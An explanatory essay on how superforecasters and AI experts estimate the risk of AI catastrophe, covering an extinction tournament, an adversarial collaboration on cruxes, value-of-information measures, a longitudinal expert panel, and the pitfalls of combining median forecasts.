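Leaving a debate with the same estimate can be rational. A superforecaster who already knew the case for AI risk, and knew that many AI experts were worried, had little reason to change their estimate after hearing both again. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, doubt that the participants behaved like good Bayesians. They think participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their own views, and that this was easier on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

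People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. A considered view of how fragile civilization is could explain this pattern, as could a gloomy temperament, but evidence about AI can't.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled being on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waiting more than a week for teammates' feedback, by which time the participant had forgotten their own reasoning. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since about 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

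Others questioned how much the experts knew. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a participant who said he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and needed more than a couple of months to absorb them.

The wording of the questions may also have mattered. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute staff member thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. Even a much weaker effect could seriously distort a figure like 0.38%.

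If Alexander was right, people should become more worried as they learn the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may have worried the others, or people who were already worried may have sought them out. A better test is to give sceptics plenty of time with the case for concern.

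### A second attempt with 22 people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week *adversarial collaboration* that the institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants were concerned about AI, and many had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both tried to summarise the other's view.

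They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. (The study's abstract gives only the final figures.)

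Much of this movement was unrelated to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited the new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release. One of them had halved an estimate of 60%, partly for this reason. Another's estimate fell only because they had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that leaves most people alive, which the study's definition doesn't count.

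Both sides could describe the other's arguments fairly well, so simple misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account omitted the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics tended to list the steps that would lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned participants did the same for survival. The two groups could therefore agree about every step and still reach opposite conclusions. With five independent steps that each have an even chance, the probability of extinction is about 3% if all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, but about 97% if all five must go right for it to survive.

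The two groups were closer on some questions than in their headline estimates. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But many of the sceptics thought 2100 was too early for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this by 2450, and the median concerned participant by 2045.

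The dispute was therefore mostly about what will happen and when. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast, and likewise found that disagreements about AI risk are more about causes and predictions than about morals.

The study probably understates how much debate would move an ordinary person. The researchers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already been through one tournament without being persuaded. Still, 80 hours of reading and discussion barely changed the sceptics' median, which is fairly strong evidence against Alexander's explanation for this group.

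### How much one answer could settle

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, near-term questions whose answers would change their long-term estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of an AI catastrophe if it was. The researchers used these figures to calculate the participant's probability of a catastrophe if the answer was no.

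Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will turn out by 2030 to be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate would rise to 28% if so and fall to 15.7% if not. The study's *value of information* measures the size of a change from p to p′ as:

p′ × log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) × log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

It then averages the two possible changes, weighted by how likely Alice thinks each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because they considered a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more important than one from 15% to 18%. The answer to the best possible question would show for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question scores about 2.1% of that maximum, which was high enough to rank near the top of the concerned group's list.

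For each participant's own best question, the median score was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. A concerned participant who starts at 25% would get a score of about 5.3% from an event that has a 20% chance of happening and would lower their estimate to about 6%. Some much-discussed questions, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year, scored zero for the median person in both groups.

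Among questions with an answer by 2030, the sceptics' top crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate if those researchers halved theirs. To explain why each group chose people it trusted, Rosenberg and colleagues favour the view that participants expected such people to change their minds only for good reasons, though group loyalty could also explain it.

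A second score, the *value of discrimination*, measures how much an answer would bring two people together. The study works through the example of a sceptic it calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael. The question is whether METR or a similar group will find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown:

| Situation | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap |
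|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Evaluators do not find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. Averaging their log odds, as the study does, gives 22%. At that probability, the expected later gap between their forecasts is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%, which the study converts to 1.2 points. No other question due by 2030 did more to narrow the gap between the two sides.

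The finding would push Blake and Yael further apart. They would move closer only if evaluators found nothing and Yael became less worried. Yael can't expect the gap to narrow on average, because Yael's possible later estimates must average to the current 22.9%. The expected narrowing appears only when we give some weight to Blake's view that the finding is less likely. If two people agree on how probable an event is, neither can expect that learning whether it happened will reduce the gap between them in percentage points, as long as the more worried person stays the more worried one.

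An ideal crux is an event that two people agree would change the risk, but whose probability they dispute. In the study's example, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and lower them below 1% if it didn't. They disagree because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. If both update as they said they would, their estimates will nearly match by 2030.

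The real participants found nothing like this, partly because 2030 is a long way from 2100. The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change them, since someone whose estimate is 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. The researchers asked about only one event at a time, so nobody knows how far several surprises together would have moved either side.

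### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

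| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

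Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. These formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Their success somewhat supports the sceptics' habit of expecting gradual change, but it is little evidence of who would notice a sudden break in a trend.

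Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so the scores give no reason to defer to either side about extinction. Most of the forecasters still had to update, because the results showed that AI was improving faster than they had expected.

The experts had assigned the Olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. Suppose a superforecaster had thought there was a 20% chance that the experts understood AI progress better, and had put the probability of human extinction from AI at 1.5% if they did and 0.1% if they didn't. Their overall estimate would have been 0.38%, which was the group's median. The gold should raise their confidence that the experts understood AI progress better from 20% to 48%, and their estimate of extinction to 0.78%. If all four results in the table were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would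 be about 65, and the estimate would rise to 1.4%. But one unexpected burst of progress could produce all four, so they are not independent, and the right figure lies between 0.78% and 1.4%.

This superforecaster should at least double their estimate but shouldn't adopt the experts' 3%, because a person can accept that AI is improving quickly and still think that killing everyone is very hard. The experts also had to revise their views, since they had given the four outcomes an average probability of only 25%. They should probably revise less, because the superforecasters' average was below 10%.

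Even the direction of the update depends on how a person interprets fast progress. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a future in which AI makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, ten participants said this would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI. Anyone who would interpret test scores this way should say so before seeing them.

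### A panel that keeps answering

A single tournament can't show how people respond to events over several years. In November 2025 the institute launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys, which also include superforecasters and members of the public.

In spring 2026, the panel's eighth survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The answers use a scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average for people who answered both times:

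| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between them. Nine months of news about AI brought the two groups closer on this question, whereas four months of debate in 2022 had hardly changed either group's view of extinction. The comparison is imperfect because an enormous impact, unlike extinction, could be good. Also, about 74% of people stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more.

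The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for an AI catastrophe if AI progress by 2030 is slow, leaving AI a capable assistant, or rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks:

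| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both figures for 2100 are below the 12% that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 tournament. But the panel consists of different people and these estimates assume particular rates of progress, so the lower figures aren't evidence that experts have become less worried. Superforecasters on the panel put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

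The tenth survey, in June and July, covered benefits. The median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The panel's medians therefore show both greater benefits and greater danger under rapid progress, which would be unexpected if a general liking or dislike of AI had produced both sets of answers.

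### What a conditional forecast commits someone to

A forecaster who estimates a 10% risk if progress is rapid can use that estimate to update later, once the pace of progress is known. Suppose they adopt the two expert medians for 2100 and give rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, leaving out the panel's middle scenario. Their overall estimate today is 4%. If progress by the end of 2030 turns out to be rapid and no catastrophe has happened, they should raise it to 9.1%, slightly below 10% because one percentage point of the original 10% was for a catastrophe before the end of 2030. If progress is slow instead, they should lower it to 1.9%.

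The forecaster shouldn't wait until 2030 to start updating their estimates. In spring 2026 the panel's experts predicted that, by the end of the year, the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. In May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the forecaster thinks such a result is twice as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, their credence in rapid progress should rise from 25% to 40%, and their estimate of catastrophe from 4% to 5.2%.

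The commitment applies only if the forecaster learns that progress was rapid and learns nothing else important. By 2030 they may also know whether researchers can control the most capable models, and that could justify a figure far from 9.1%. They would then need to explain what else they had learned. Having grown used to rapid AI progress would not justify the change.

People may not be able to predict how new evidence will change their estimates, though, especially if they have thought about it only briefly. In the 2023 collaboration, concerned participants started with a median estimate of 25% for existential catastrophe. They then considered a future in which AI kills people in two separate events, the second deadlier than the first. Their median estimate for that future was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, perhaps because some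 decided that the deaths would frighten governments into acting. Concerned participants also tended to predict that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates substantially during the project because of growing political attention.

A conditional forecast also doesn't measure the condition's effect. The panel's 10% is five times its 2%, but slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily divide the risk by five. Futures with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between companies, and a slowdown might leave that competition in place.

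### Medians are not one person's beliefs

The calculation of 4% was for one imaginary forecaster who held both medians. The panel as a whole may contain nobody like that, and its medians need not fit together. Suppose three people all give rapid progress a 50% chance:

| Forecaster | If rapid | If slow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Second | 1% | 41% | 21% |
| Third | 41% | 1% | 21% |
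| Median | 1% | 1% | 21% |

Each person's estimates are consistent, but the median risk is 1% whether or not progress is rapid and 21% overall. A single person with those beliefs would be irrational. The averages are consistent in this example, at 14.3% in all three columns, because everyone gives rapid progress the same probability.

In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's medians did not combine as one person's estimates should. On the short version of the question about AI copying itself and evading shutdown, the group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if the answer was yes and 12% if it was no, and its median probability of a yes was 40%. A person with those three estimates would put the overall risk at 15.2%, but the group's median was 25% at the start and 20% at the end. Not everyone answered every question, which can add to such mismatches. The institute was therefore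 right not to divide one median by another when it estimated how much of the total catastrophic risk comes from AI. It calculated the share for each panelist and then took the median, which was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

Dates can mislead in a similar way. The median expert in the eighth survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming that happens, the median estimate of the date was 2050. Someone who held both views would give only a 40% chance of it happening by 2050, which is half of 80%, and their estimate would not reach 50% until some years later.

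Someone who wants to combine the panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress also needs to know how likely each scenario is, but the survey asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The institute's first summary reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a reader warned that this might well have misreported the answers. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute then revised its wording, but anyone who had already used 23% as the probability of rapid progress needs to redo their calculation.
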